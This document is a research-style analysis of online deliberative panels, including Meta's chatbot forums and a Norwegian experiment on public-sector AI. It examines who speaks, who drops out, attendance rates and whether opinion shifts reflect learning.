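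Facilitation also differed between the online and in-person discussions. *Equality of Participation* (Showers, Tindall and Davies, 2015), the slides for a talk on the study, notes that the online discussions had light facilitation or none. The short in-person discussions had active facilitators, which may be why they were more equal.

The study did not find that meeting online put women, older people or less educated people at a disadvantage. Women spoke significantly less than men in the two-hour in-person sessions but not in the online audio groups. Even in person, gender explained only about 2% of the variation in how much people said. Better-educated people tended to speak more in every setting, and the gap was no wider online. Older participants spoke more than younger ones online.

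Race was an exception. In the online audio groups, White participants spoke more and Black participants less. The two-hour in-person sessions had a similar gap, but a gap remained only in the two online settings after accounting for age and education. The researchers treat this result as provisional and suggest that the lack of facilitation may be responsible.

Surveys alone would have given a misleading picture of how equally people spoke. In three of the four methods, Black participants rated the discussion as more equal than White participants did, even though they often spoke less. They may have been comparing it with worse experiences elsewhere, or may care about something other than how many words each person says.

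### Writing instead of speaking

Using the mixed method, researchers followed the same people as they talked in person and then on a message board. Among those who posted on the board, women had said less than men in person, but the difference online was not significant. Being able to write at any time may help people who find it hard to interrupt.

The evidence for this gain is weak. The correlation between being a woman and contributing fewer words was −0.135 in person and −0.080 online. Only one of these is statistically significant, but they are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out everyone who never posted, and the board was mainly for questions and personal stories. People who posted had already spoken more than the others in person, so the board did little to bring in quiet members.

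*Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues, 2021) examines 275 live text discussions with over 1,600 participants and trained human moderators. Participants couldn't talk over one another, and they saw only each other's first names and a random avatar. Men and women contributed about equally, regardless of how many women were in the group or whether the moderator was a woman. Non-white participants contributed less, as did the oldest participants.

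These participants were not randomly assigned to text or speech, and many were university students. Still, the findings on gender and race resemble those from the Community Forum. Hiding faces and preventing interruptions may help women without closing racial gaps, which could come from differences in internet access, familiarity with the format, or how welcome people feel.

University courses are a looser comparison. *Gender Differences in Class Participation in Online versus In-Person Core CS Courses* (2024) found that men's average score for posting on the course forum was 1.5 to 1.7 times women's when classes met in person. The gap disappeared in online versions of the same courses, because men's scores fell in one course and mostly because women's scores rose in the other. Both versions used a written forum, so something other than writing explains the change, perhaps including who took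 the online courses.

### What the original trial found about learning

Equal speaking time has limited value if the discussion achieves little. In the Community Forum, the online audio groups gained no more knowledge than people who only read the materials, after Carman and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups. The online groups shifted on only one of six attitudes, the importance of knowing the medical evidence, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The longest in-person method produced a shift of 0.27 points on the same attitude and a clear gain in knowledge.

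Even the two-hour in-person session significantly increased knowledge, though it had less than half the discussion time of the online groups. The paper compares each method only with reading, so this does not prove that meeting in person was better. But the findings are less favourable to online discussion than those from Finland, where opinions moved by similar amounts online and in person. Part of the reason may be that the Finnish participants could see one another, while the 2012 groups had only audio.

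According to American Institutes for Research's *Study Finds ‘Public Deliberation’ Effectively Captures Informed Views*, knowledge rose by similar amounts across racial, ethnic and educational groups. This result combines all the discussion methods, but it suggests that people who spoke less did not necessarily learn less.

Everyone in the trial needed internet access to take part, including those who met in person, because otherwise the in-person groups would have included people who could never have joined online. This made the comparison fairer, and the organisers did accept people with limited access and few computer skills. But it also limits every comparison in the trial to people who were already online in 2012, so neither the finding of "no online penalty" nor the data on speaking time covers people without a connection.

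### Gender in online panels on AI

There is less evidence on panels about AI, and the most relevant comes from Meta's 2023 Community Forum on chatbots, an online Deliberative Poll with 1,541 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone) measures participation by how often people spoke, interrupted and voted. Including interruptions and votes is useful because someone who says little can still help decide when the group moves on.

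Alexandra Cirone presented the gender results at the London School of Economics. The announcement of her talk, LSE's *Gender dynamics in online deliberation* (2025), reports a persistent gap in engagement between men and women but doesn't give its size. Random assignment gave some groups more women than others, but the number of women made surprisingly little difference to people's satisfaction or to their sense that they could have an effect. Adding more women to a group is an obvious remedy, and in-person experiments suggest that it can help under some decision rules. The number of women may matter less in a Deliberative Poll because groups don't make a decision.

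Open forums are probably far less equal than a panel in which men speak for a third longer than women. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that on Reddit, users whom a program classified as female wrote 3% of comments about technology and computing, compared with 22% across the four subjects studied. The classification is only a guess, and anyone can join or leave a Reddit thread. But a company that used such comments to learn what the public thinks about AI would hear mostly from men.

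*Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on mass online deliberation, found few studies that considered gender in the design of automated facilitation. Only 13 of the studies it examined reported their participants' gender balance.

### Equal time, unequal influence

People can have more or less influence on a group than their speaking time suggests. In Shaping Our Future, some people talked far more than others without moving the group towards their views. This may be because the briefing materials and experts reached everyone equally, and because a person's sixth speech may add little to the first five.

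People who speak for the same amount of time can still have unequal influence. Suppose Ana and Ben each speak for four minutes. Ben speaks first, and the next three people respond to his point. Ana later raises a different problem, but the group is still discussing Ben's point and nobody responds to hers. A log of speaking times would not capture this difference. Researchers would have to trace which arguments other people answered or repeated, and a speaking queue makes this harder because replies often come several turns late.

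Listeners may also give the same words different weight. Edana Beauvais found in 2021 that identical arguments carried less authority when they seemed to come from a woman than from a man. In an experiment in rural Malawi, researchers varied the number of women in six-person groups discussing how to stop over-harvesting in community forests. Each woman had more influence in groups with more women because the conversation turned to subjects that women tended to know more about, not because women talked for longer.

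Scoring the quality of what people say does not solve the problem either. Working-class participants in Europolis justified their opinions about as well as others did. They scored lower mainly because they did not mention the global economy, and the researchers treated mentioning it as a sign of concern for the common good. The formality score in Shaping Our Future has a similar weakness. Using many pronouns lowers the score, so someone who tells a story about losing a job may score poorly even while making an excellent point.

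AI can broaden what a group discusses without changing who speaks. In an experiment with volunteers in the UK, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a chatbot widened the range of arguments, even when people knew it was an AI. Participants also rated how far the discussion included the views of marginalised groups. A bot could raise that rating by presenting such views while the people who hold them stay silent. That might improve the group's decision without making participation more equal.

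### Who chose the terms of the debate?

Some critics think that even equal influence during a discussion would not be enough. Pottle (2024), in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, argues that people arrive with shared concepts and assumptions spread by news media, politicians and popular culture, which pay more attention to advantaged groups. Arguments that fit these familiar ideas sound natural, while others need a long explanation before anyone can consider them, a disadvantage that fair discussion rules do not remove.

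Pottle's example is criminal justice. Opponents of the death penalty have had success arguing that courts sometimes convict innocent people. This argument challenges only mistaken convictions and leaves in place the idea that punishment should be about retribution. A former prisoner who questions retribution itself has a harder task, because public debate took shape largely without prisoners. Even a sympathetic audience that follows every rule of good discussion may not understand the former prisoner's argument.

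A domination score near 50% could occur even in a debate that favored the more advantaged group from the start, because the scores measure movement from people's initial positions. If women and men, or workers and managers, already think about a subject in terms that suit the more advantaged group, their initial positions may be similar, so there is no separate position for the discussion to move them toward.

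The objection applies equally to in-person and online panels. It also applies to opinion polls and elections, which give people even less opportunity to question the terms of a debate, so it is a weak argument for preferring an ordinary survey to a panel. It is still a good reason not to treat equal speaking time as proof that a panel heard every side.

Software facilitation may make the problem slightly worse. The Stanford platform can prompt participants to consider an argument they have neglected, but only if it is on the organisers' list. On a panel about AI agents, the list might cover privacy, errors and convenience but leave out whether employers should be allowed to replace people with agents. Human facilitators can exclude subjects too, but participants can argue with them, as members of the Snohomish County assembly did.

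Pottle proposes reforming institutions such as the news media, which no panel organiser can do. But organisers can test how much their own framing matters. They could ask people from groups with little say over AI, such as data labellers or call-centre workers, to write a second set of briefing materials, then randomly assign each set to half of the groups. If the two halves reached different conclusions, the choice of terms would have affected the result, even if everyone had spoken equally.

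## Who joins online panels and who drops out

An online panel can lose people at five stages. They may be missing from the recruitment list, decline the invitation, accept it but not turn up, miss part of the discussion, or skip the final survey. Most people whom organisers approach never reach a discussion, so speaking records don't include them.

### One forum from start to finish

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots shows how the losses add up. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States whether they were interested in a series of online discussions. The table combines the paper's figures with Gelauff and colleagues' count of the people who reached a discussion room.

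| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 16,344 | – |
| Said they were interested | 5,476 | 34% |
| Received an invitation (the others became the control group) | 3,974 | 73% |
| Entered at least one room | 1,602 | 40% |
| Completed the final survey | 1,545 | 96% |

About 60% of the people who had expressed interest and received an invitation never joined a room, but very few of those who joined dropped out. At the in-person assembly in Snohomish County, eight of the 40 places were empty on the first day. The two figures aren't equivalent, because ticking "interested" in a survey is a much weaker commitment than accepting one of 40 paid places. Meta's organisers seem to have expected heavy losses, since they wanted 200 participants per country and invited about five people for each place.

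Brazil had the highest share of people who expressed interest (38%) but the lowest turnout among those invited (32%, against 40–44% elsewhere). In the Brazilian control group, whose members only had to fill in surveys, 77% completed the final one, compared with 61% in the American control group. So something about attending a live video event over a weekend, rather than a general unwillingness to follow through, probably kept Brazilians away. Poor connections or crowded homes are plausible reasons.

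### Who is on the list

Meeting online lets organisers recruit from a much wider area. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse (shared virtual spaces) covered 32 countries and 19 languages, which would have been extremely expensive in person. But YouGov's panels are opt-in, meaning people sign up to answer surveys online, so someone who rarely uses the internet is unlikely to be on them.

One sign of this is how many participants had already used AI. In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, between 60% and 64% of participants in each country had used it or a similar chatbot. In Germany the figure was 62%, although half of the participants were over 54. These shares look high for a whole adult population. Weighting the sample by age, gender and education would not correct an excess of AI users, and comparing participants with the control group would not reveal it,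 because both groups came from the same YouGov panels.

Chang and colleagues found that where chatbot users and non-users differed, non-users were generally more cautious. Suppose 60% of users and 40% of non-users support a proposal. It would get 52% support on a panel where 60% of people use chatbots, but 46% in a population where 30% do. The gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed after discussion, which reduces the panel's error but does not remove it.

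Finland's Citizens' Parliament used a better list, posting letters to 30,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 7.8% signed up. A letter reaches people who never join survey panels, though they still need a way to take part. Even assemblies that meet mostly in person can require digital skills. Invitees to a Finnish assembly in early 2025, which met over two weekends in Helsinki and two evenings online, had to volunteer through an electronic form, according to the University of Turku. Anyone who couldn't manage the form was excluded before the organisers chose the 54 members.

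### How a missing age group changed one result

Older people were under-represented in the Finnish trial, even though invitations went out by post. Grönlund and colleagues call the gap slight, but the oldest group had 113 participants, when a proportional sample would have had about 191. Part of the gap was deliberate, because the organisers sent extra invitations to younger and less educated people, who are harder to recruit. The table below shows each age group's view on allowing a trial of supervised rooms for drug users, on a scale from 0 to 10.

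| Age | Share of participants | Share of population | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 35–49 | 25.3% | 23.6% | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| 50–64 | 18.8% | 23.6% | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 65 and over | 16.8% | 28.5% | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The oldest participants started out most opposed and changed their minds most. Weighting each age group by its share of the population gives an average of 5.1 before and 6.0 after, instead of the published 5.5 and 6.2. The shortage of older people therefore made the public look more favourable at the start and the shift look smaller, 0.7 points rather than 0.9. This correction assumes that the older people who stayed away would have reacted like those who came. That may overstate how favourably they would have reacted if they stayed away because they disliked the subject or the technology.

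These figures combine all three arms of the trial, so they can't show whether older people were harder to recruit for the online groups than for the hotel. Older people who didn't want their format chosen by lottery may not have signed up.

There is even less evidence on income and disability. The Finnish organisers compared participants with the population on sex, age, language, education and constituency, while the Meta report describes its participants by gender, age and education. *Harnessing digital tools for democratic deliberation* warns that older people, people on low incomes, rural residents and people with weak digital skills may find it harder to take part online, but this warning is based on earlier research, not on measurements from the climate assemblies the paper covers. For people with disabilities, the effect probably depends on the disability. Someone who finds travel exhausting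 may be able to attend only online, while someone who speaks slowly may struggle with 45-second turns, and these opposite effects would cancel out in a single figure for "disabled participants".

### How much of the discussion people attended

Spreading sessions over several evenings helps people who can't give up a whole day, but it also gives everyone more chances not to come back. Gelauff and colleagues publish the figures for a rough attendance rate for each of the 54 events in their table:

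attendance = hours people spent in rooms / (people assigned to a room × hours scheduled per person)

| Event | People assigned | Hours in rooms | Scheduled hours | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and health, July 2025 | 299 | 295 | 3.8 | 26% |
| Frontier AI and AI wearables, November 2025 | 600 | 1,018 | 5.0 | 34% |
| Meta forum on the metaverse, 2022 | 7,863 | 19,060 | 5.0 | 48% |
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,602 | 3,243 | 3.8 | 53% |
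| Finnish trial, platform arm, 2023 | 266 | 934 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Taiwan, AI regulation, 2024 | 468 | 582 | 2.0 | 62% |
| AI agents, November 2025 | 535 | 903 | 2.5 | 68% |
| Nepalese trial, platform arm, 2025 | 268 | 315 | 1.5 | 78% |

A rate of 48% does not mean that 52% of people dropped out, for several reasons.

Some people are counted twice, because a participant who switches devices or mistypes an email address when logging in as a guest may get a second username. Unreliable equipment can therefore make attendance look worse than it was. *Beyond Polarization* analyses 6,342 of the 7,863 people counted in Meta's 2022 forum. Even if the other 1,521 were all duplicates who added no hours, attendance would rise only to 60%.

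Groups can also finish early if participants vote to move on, and the scheduled time includes a few minutes of slack, so even perfect attendance would usually give a rate below 100%.

The organisers may also have scheduled some people for only part of an event. The November 2025 event on frontier AI and wearables is probably an example. It covered two topics, and the panel on wearables had only 319 people. If each person was scheduled to discuss only one topic for 2.5 hours, the attendance rate doubles from 34% to 68%, the same as for the event on AI agents that month. Something similar might explain the very low figure for AI and health.

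One error has the opposite effect. Since March 2021, the software has been able to assign people to rooms when they arrive, so someone who accepts an invitation but never logs in may not be counted at all.

Of the 54 events, the 14 with a single session had a median attendance of 79%, and the 40 with two or more sessions had a median of 62%. Single-session events can't lose people between sessions, so most of the 17-point gap may come from people who attended once and didn't return. The comparison is rough, because several of the single-session events were for school or university students, whose teachers may have made sure they stayed.

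By this standard, Taiwan's event was typical and both Meta forums were below average. A high completion rate can also hide low attendance, as it did at the 2023 forum. Almost everyone who entered a room there completed the final survey, but even if all the recorded hours belonged to the 1,545 people who completed it, they averaged only 2.1 of the 3.8 hours of small-group discussion. Some people whose answers count as "after deliberation" must have missed much of the discussion.

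### How dropout can distort opinion change

Suppose 100 people start a panel and 80 finish it. The 80 raise their support for a proposal by an average of 1 point. The other 20 left because they found the arguments unconvincing, and their views haven't changed. The organisers report a rise of 1.0, but the average rise among all 100 is 0.8. If the 20 had instead lowered their support by 1 point, the average rise would be 0.6.

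Comparing everyone who answered the first survey with everyone who answered the last can even show a shift when nobody has changed their mind. If the 80 who finish rate a proposal 6 throughout and the 20 who leave rate it 2, the average rises from 5.2 to 6.0. Researchers avoid this by using only people who answered both surveys, as the Stanford reports generally do, but that doesn't solve the first problem.

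Nobody knows what the missing people would have thought, but it is possible to work out how much they could matter. If a share *r* of people answer both surveys and change by an average of *C*, and the others would have changed by *M*, then:

true average change = *r* × *C* + (1 − *r*) × *M*

The missing people would cancel the result completely if *M* were −*C* × *r* / (1 − *r*). The table applies this formula to a hypothetical rise of half a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

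| Event and starting point | Started | Analysed | Share | Change in missing people that would cancel a 0.5-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2022, from entering a room | 7,863 | 6,342 | 81% | −2.1 |
| Shaping Our Future, from entering a room | 727 | 617 | 85% | −2.8 |
| Finnish platform arm, from entering a room | 266 | 237 | 89% | −4.1 |
| Meta 2023, from entering a room | 1,602 | 1,529 | 95% | −10.5 |
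| Meta 2023, from the invitation | 3,974 | 1,529 | 38% | −0.3 |

People who dropped out after arriving at Meta's 2023 forum could not have cancelled the shift, because they would have had to fall 10.5 points, which is impossible on this scale. At the 2022 forum, they would have needed to move 2.1 points in the opposite direction, which is possible but unlikely. But a move of just 0.3 points the other way among people who were invited but never came would have erased the shift. Chang and colleagues describe their results as generalisable to each country's population, and that claim depends on the people who never came as well as those who left early.

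The most cautious estimate allows for the largest possible change among the missing people. If those missing in 2022 began at an average of 5, their average could have moved by at most 5 points either way, so the true change would lie between −0.6 and 1.4 and could be a fall or a rise. Reaching either end would require every missing person to finish at the same extreme, so a range based on milder assumptions is more useful. If the missing people's average changed by anything from −0.5 to 0.5, the true rise would be between 0.3 and 0.5.

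Other gaps don't appear in the table. *Beyond Polarization* leaves out anyone who chose "no opinion" on a question in either survey, and assumes that this causes no bias. Someone who began with no opinion and ended with a firm one may have gained the most from the event, but isn't counted in the average. The records also don't always agree. The platform's table lists 186 people for the September 2025 event on AI policies, while the Stanford lab's report gives 202 participants, and dropout can't explain a final number that is larger than the first.

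### The control group loses different people

*Beyond Polarization* describes the split between participants and controls in Meta's 2023 forum as random, but the two groups were no longer directly comparable by the final survey. Of the controls, 74% completed it, compared with 39% of the people invited to the event. The controls who completed it include most of the interested people assigned to that group, whereas the participants also had to be free that weekend, have working equipment and be keen enough to come.

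Researchers can estimate limits on the bias from dropout by trimming the control group. This method assumes that everyone who finished the event would also have finished the surveys as a control. Such people should then make up about 53% of the controls who finished (39 / 74), but researchers can't tell which 53%. They therefore calculate the controls' average change twice, once without the 47% who rose most and once without the 47% who fell most. The fair comparison lies between these two averages. If individual changes among controls were roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 2 points, this range would be about 3 points wide, far too wide to confirm a typical shift.

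A cheaper solution is to send the final survey to everyone on the invitation list. In 2023 the organisers sent it only to controls and to people who had attended. With answers from the no-shows as well, they could have used the original random split:

effect on people who attended = (change among everyone invited − change among controls) / share of invited people who attended

If invited people's scores rose by 0.2 points more than those of controls and 40% of them attended, the estimated effect on those who attended would be 0.5 points (0.2 divided by 0.4). This estimate is valid only if an invitation alone doesn't change anyone's views and most of the no-shows reply to the survey. It would still be far better than guessing what the no-shows think.

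### Do online panels lose more people?

Comparing dropout between formats would require knowing how many people the organisers assigned to each format and how many of them finished. The Finnish report gives only the number who finished. The organisers aimed for 600 participants and invited extra people because they expected cancellations.

In-person attendance matched Grönlund's plan exactly, while the online arms had 71 more people than planned. If the organisers invited the same proportion of extra people to each format, the in-person arm must have lost a larger share of them. But hotel places are expensive, so the organisers may have capped in-person places at 200. The online participants also had technical help and could test the platforms in advance, so even a clear result would apply only to panels with that kind of support.

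Online attendance in the Nepalese trial was 78%, almost exactly the median for a single-session event, although many of the other events took place in rich countries. The platform's records have no matching figure for in-person attendance. Nesta reports that its British trial had 280 participants in total, but not how many took part in each format or how many failed to turn up.

The pandemic forced several assemblies online, which might have filled this gap. Of the 11 national climate assemblies in *Harnessing digital tools for democratic deliberation*, three met entirely online, six mixed formats and two met in person. Scotland's online assembly had 105 members and Germany's had 160, but the chapter lists only each assembly's size, not how many members attended each session. King and Smith found only a few case studies of deliberative events held online during the pandemic, most of them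 experimental.

Attendance figures from the lockdown years would be hard to interpret. People had few other plans for a Saturday, which should have raised attendance, but illness and closed schools should have lowered it. Spain's assembly worked mainly online but held its votes in person to keep members engaged, though it let those who couldn't travel vote remotely. Its organisers evidently worried that people would lose interest online, but no Spanish assembly voted entirely online, so there is no comparison to show whether they were right.

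### Payment, equipment and training

Organisers have many ideas for keeping participants, but hardly anyone has tested them separately. Besides help with internet and childcare costs, Gelauff and colleagues suggest stipends for renting equipment or a quiet room. Their platform runs in a web browser, so participants don't have to install an app, and it has offered a helpdesk and optional subtitles since April 2020. These measures are sensible, but the platform's attendance figures don't show which features made a difference, because the events also varied in topic, length and country.

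When the Finnish organisers asked participants why they had come, the strongest reason was wanting to help develop Finnish democracy, which scored 4.4 out of 5. Next were the personal letter, at 4.1, interest in the topics and a sense of civic duty. The €200 payment was on the list but not among these top four. This doesn't show that money is unimportant, because people like to give public-spirited reasons and the survey didn't cover those who had stayed at home because €200 wouldn't make up for a lost shift.

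*Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, summarises an EU-funded project's recommendations, which include childcare, transport, digital training and regular check-ins throughout an assembly. The project focuses on people who face several disadvantages at once, whom ordinary quotas can miss. A panel could meet its quotas for older people and for disabled people without including any older disabled person who lives alone and has no computer. The project is testing its approach in three pilot assemblies, including one in Colchester that ended in early 2026, but the article does not report any effect on attendance.

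Organisers of a large panel could easily test this by randomly offering half of the invitees a practice call and a loan of equipment, then comparing attendance between the two halves. Detecting a rise in attendance from 40% to 50% would take roughly 390 invitees in each half. Meta invited ten times that many people to its 2023 forum. With a sample that large, organisers could also check whether the offer worked better for people over 65 or people without a degree, which matters more for representativeness than overall attendance.

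### Are the participants who they claim to be?

Opt-in panels attract some people who regularly answer surveys for small payments. These professional survey-takers may answer carefully, but they spend more time online than most people and know how questionnaires work. A weekend of live discussion probably deters those who want quick money. Members of the control group only have to complete two surveys, so that group may include more of these people than the discussion group does.

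A harder problem is that AI can answer as a respondent who doesn't exist. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports giving AI models the kind of questionnaire that panel members answer. Someone could secretly do the same to collect payments under several names.

A few fake respondents would usually weaken a result rather than create one. If 10% of the answers came from software that gave the same ratings both times, a real shift of 0.5 points would appear as 0.45. Deliberate manipulation would be more serious. Someone who controlled 5% of the answers and raised each by 4 points would add 0.2 points to the average, which could be enough to change a close result.

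Consistency checks will not catch a capable AI model. In both Meta forums, members of the control group kept a more stable order from the first survey to the second than participants did, on more than 90% of questions. This counts against the control group being full of people clicking at random, but a model that remembers its invented character would also give stable answers.

Live discussion makes faking harder, though how much depends on the rules. In the Finnish trial, people replied to a personal letter, used their real names and appeared on camera. The Stanford platform can be less strict. Guests type in their own "real name", participants have been able to change their screen names since 2024, and anyone without an active video stream appears as an avatar. Even on camera, a person could read out remarks written by a chatbot without the video revealing it. The platform's participant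 counts don't separate suspected fakes from ordinary accounts, so they can't be used to estimate how common faking is.

Checking identity matters even more when an assembly votes online, because a single vote can decide whether a recommendation passes. *Harnessing digital tools for democratic deliberation* describes the difficulty of verifying remote voters without invading their privacy. Stricter checks can also exclude the people organisers most want to reach. Requiring a camera makes it harder to pose as someone else, but it shuts out people with slow connections and people who don't want strangers to see their homes. Organisers could instead check each person's equipment and identity in a short private video call before the event, then let them join by audio. Someone who couldn't make a video call could take the invitation letter to a local library and join from there.

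## How opinions change in online panels on AI

People who complete an online panel on AI tend to change their opinions somewhat. Organisers present the new opinions as the public's considered view, but whether that description is accurate depends on why people changed their minds.

A good change in opinion would have several features. Participants would know more afterwards, preferably as measured by a test rather than their own estimate. Their new opinions would be connected to the reasons they heard, so that someone who now sees a risk as serious also wants more protection against it. The change would last at least until somebody acted on it, and it would not come only from following the group or from a one-sided briefing. A change can have some of these features without the others. For example, someone who carefully reads a one-sided leaflet will do well on a quiz about it, even if their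 opinion changed only because the leaflet was one-sided.

### The Norwegian experiment

The best-controlled experiment on AI took place in Norway in June and September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues asked people to consider whether the state could use AI to help decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and who gets parole (*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, 2024). Norway used AI for none of these, though some other countries have models that predict reoffending, as Arnesen explains in *Enhancing public sector AI*.

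The researchers recruited 207 people from 24,001 names drawn at random from the population register, then divided them into a group of 118 that discussed AI and a group of 89 that discussed carbon capture and storage. Both groups answered the same survey questions about AI. Everyone received briefing materials, put questions to experts, and spent five hours on the Stanford platform, where software facilitated the discussions.

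The Norwegian control group is better than most because its members also turned up for a discussion, theirs on carbon storage. Controls usually just fill in two surveys, so comparing them with participants mixes the effect of the subject with the effect of spending a day being consulted. It also compares people who turned up with people who never had to. People willing to spend five hours on carbon storage are probably fairly similar to those willing to spend that long on AI, although the group that discussed AI did start out rating its knowledge of AI slightly higher.

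The supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) gives each group's average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), where 4 is neutral. The last column shows the AI group's change minus the control group's change.

| Use of AI | Discussed AI | Discussed carbon storage | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | 0.88 |
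| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | 0.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | 0.97 |

These are large effects for a five-hour event. On parole, the average participant went from mild opposition to mild support. The estimates from the researchers' own model are slightly higher for all three effects, between 0.85 and 1.00. Their confidence intervals extend 0.5 to 0.6 points either way, so the true effects could be under half a point or well over one.

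Participants' ratings of their own knowledge also improved compared with the controls, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale for AI in general and by about 0.5 for how the authorities currently settle refugees and choose people for sick-leave meetings. Their average rating for AI still ended up between "somewhat good" and "little" knowledge.

### Did they learn, or did the materials persuade them?

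Arnesen and colleagues describe their key finding as greater support after people had learned more about the specific uses of AI. That sequence doesn't show that the knowledge caused the support. Nobody tested what participants had learned, and most people would say they knew more about a subject after spending five hours on it, whether or not they had understood it.

The result for parole is the hardest to explain by what participants learned about specific uses. Support rose by similar amounts for all three uses, even though a system that helps choose whom to invite to a meeting can do far less harm than one that helps decide who stays in prison. If participants had judged each use on its merits, support should have risen more for one than for the other. The similar increases look more like general reassurance about AI. Participants still distinguished between the uses, since parole remained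 the least popular, and general reassurance may be reasonable for people who had imagined something worse.

Briefing materials that favoured AI would produce the same pattern. The control group can't rule this out because its members read about carbon storage instead. Like the Finnish trial, the experiment can't separate the effect of the materials from the effect of the discussion.

Other studies cast doubt on the explanation that people come to like any technology they spend a day learning about. In *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies* (Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues, 2026), randomly drawn Norwegians discussed five ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Compared with a control group, their ratings of one option rose by 0.29 on a four-point scale, and their ratings of the other four did not change significantly.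 CSPO's *Carbon Dioxide Removal (CDR) Technology Public Forums and Application to Governance Frameworks* reports that participants in a separate set of forums became more familiar with carbon removal, while their opinions of it mostly stayed the same. These results don't show whether the Norwegian participants' support for AI came from good arguments or from a favourable selection of them.

fAIrgov, the research project behind the experiment, reports in *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* that knowledge and support rose together over several years in surveys of the wider Norwegian population. The project also compared 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. The administrators said they knew the most about AI and were the keenest on using it to resettle refugees, while citizens were the most sceptical. This fits the idea that knowledge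 leads to support, but the two groups could also disagree simply because administrators would use these systems and citizens would be subject to them.

Education may also have skewed the results, since 61% of the participants had a higher education, compared with 37% of everyone in the random draw. As a check, the researchers weighted the results for age, gender and county, which made almost no difference, but they did not weight for education. If graduates warm to AI more readily than other people, the effect in the whole population would be smaller.

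### What Meta's controls reveal

Meta's 2023 panel on chatbots was much larger, with 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls across four countries. The Stanford lab directed the design, working with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Chang and colleagues explain that an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and also provided many of the experts. Participants who doubted something in the briefing could ask the experts, but because of this overlap the experts were not a fully independent check.

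One of the clearest shifts in opinion was on whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations to improve their experience without telling them. Participants rated this from 0 to 10.

| Country | Participants | Their change | Controls' change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (n.s.) |
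| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

*n.s. = not statistically significant*

Support fell by nearly a point among participants in Germany and the United States. It also fell in the control groups, who only filled in surveys, by about half as much in Germany and over a third as much in the United States. Answering the first survey may have been enough to make them think about the subject.

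Support rose for the opposite proposal, which would let chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can see and delete their history. The effect was 0.99 points in Spain, 0.57 in Brazil and 0.51 in the United States, with a smaller, non-significant rise in Germany. Both results fit the view that companies may use personal data if people know about it and have control over it, and this consistency is what we would expect if opinion changes were linked to reasons.

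Results elsewhere are more mixed. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries. Of the 144 differences, 30 were significant, whereas about seven would be expected by chance. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but on most proposals the shift was too small to distinguish from that of the controls. The lab rightly says that it is also useful to know which opinions survive counterarguments.

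The German results need the most caution. Before the event, German participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, compared with one to three in the other countries. Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on these 13 proposals, and in all five the gap between the groups was smaller afterwards. When groups start unusually far apart partly by chance, the gap tends to shrink anyway, so some of these effects may have nothing to do with deliberation.

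One of the five was about using a chatbot to help with a relationship without telling the other person. Compared with the control groups, deliberation seemed to lower support for this by 0.73 points in Brazil and raise it by 0.45 in Germany. But German participants' support fell by about 0.1, and the apparent rise exists only because the German controls' support fell by almost 0.6. The difference between the two countries therefore may not reflect national culture.

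### More positive about AI, and more aware of its faults

After the 2023 panel, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points in each country. The largest rise was in Spain, from 66% to 75%. Chang and colleagues present this as a change that followed deliberation, but they don't compare it with the change among controls. Since much of the shift on some other questions also appeared among controls, it is unclear how much of the rise in optimism came from the panel.

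Participants also became more critical of chatbots in some respects. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose in all four countries, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Agreement that chatbots raise privacy concerns also rose in all four. These increases suggest that the briefing was not purely promotional. In the United States, the share who wanted a chatbot to say it was a bot with every answer fell from 34% to 19%, while more people chose a periodic reminder or a notice at sign-up.

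Unlike the Norwegian researchers, the organisers tested knowledge, using five factual questions that participants could answer from the briefing. Germans improved most on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, from 40% correct to 60%. But the average gain across the five questions was about 11 percentage points in Germany, 9 in Spain and the United States, and only 4 in Brazil. Even afterwards, no more than 41% in any country knew what kind of data large language models learn from.

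Opinions did not consistently change more in countries where participants learned more. Participants in Brazil learned least, but Brazil had seven significant effects, including the largest on any proposal. Participants in the United States learned more than twice as much, and the country had four. These results don't support the simple explanation that people change their minds because they learn the facts, but four countries are too few to settle the question, and five quiz questions cover only a small part of what participants might have learned.

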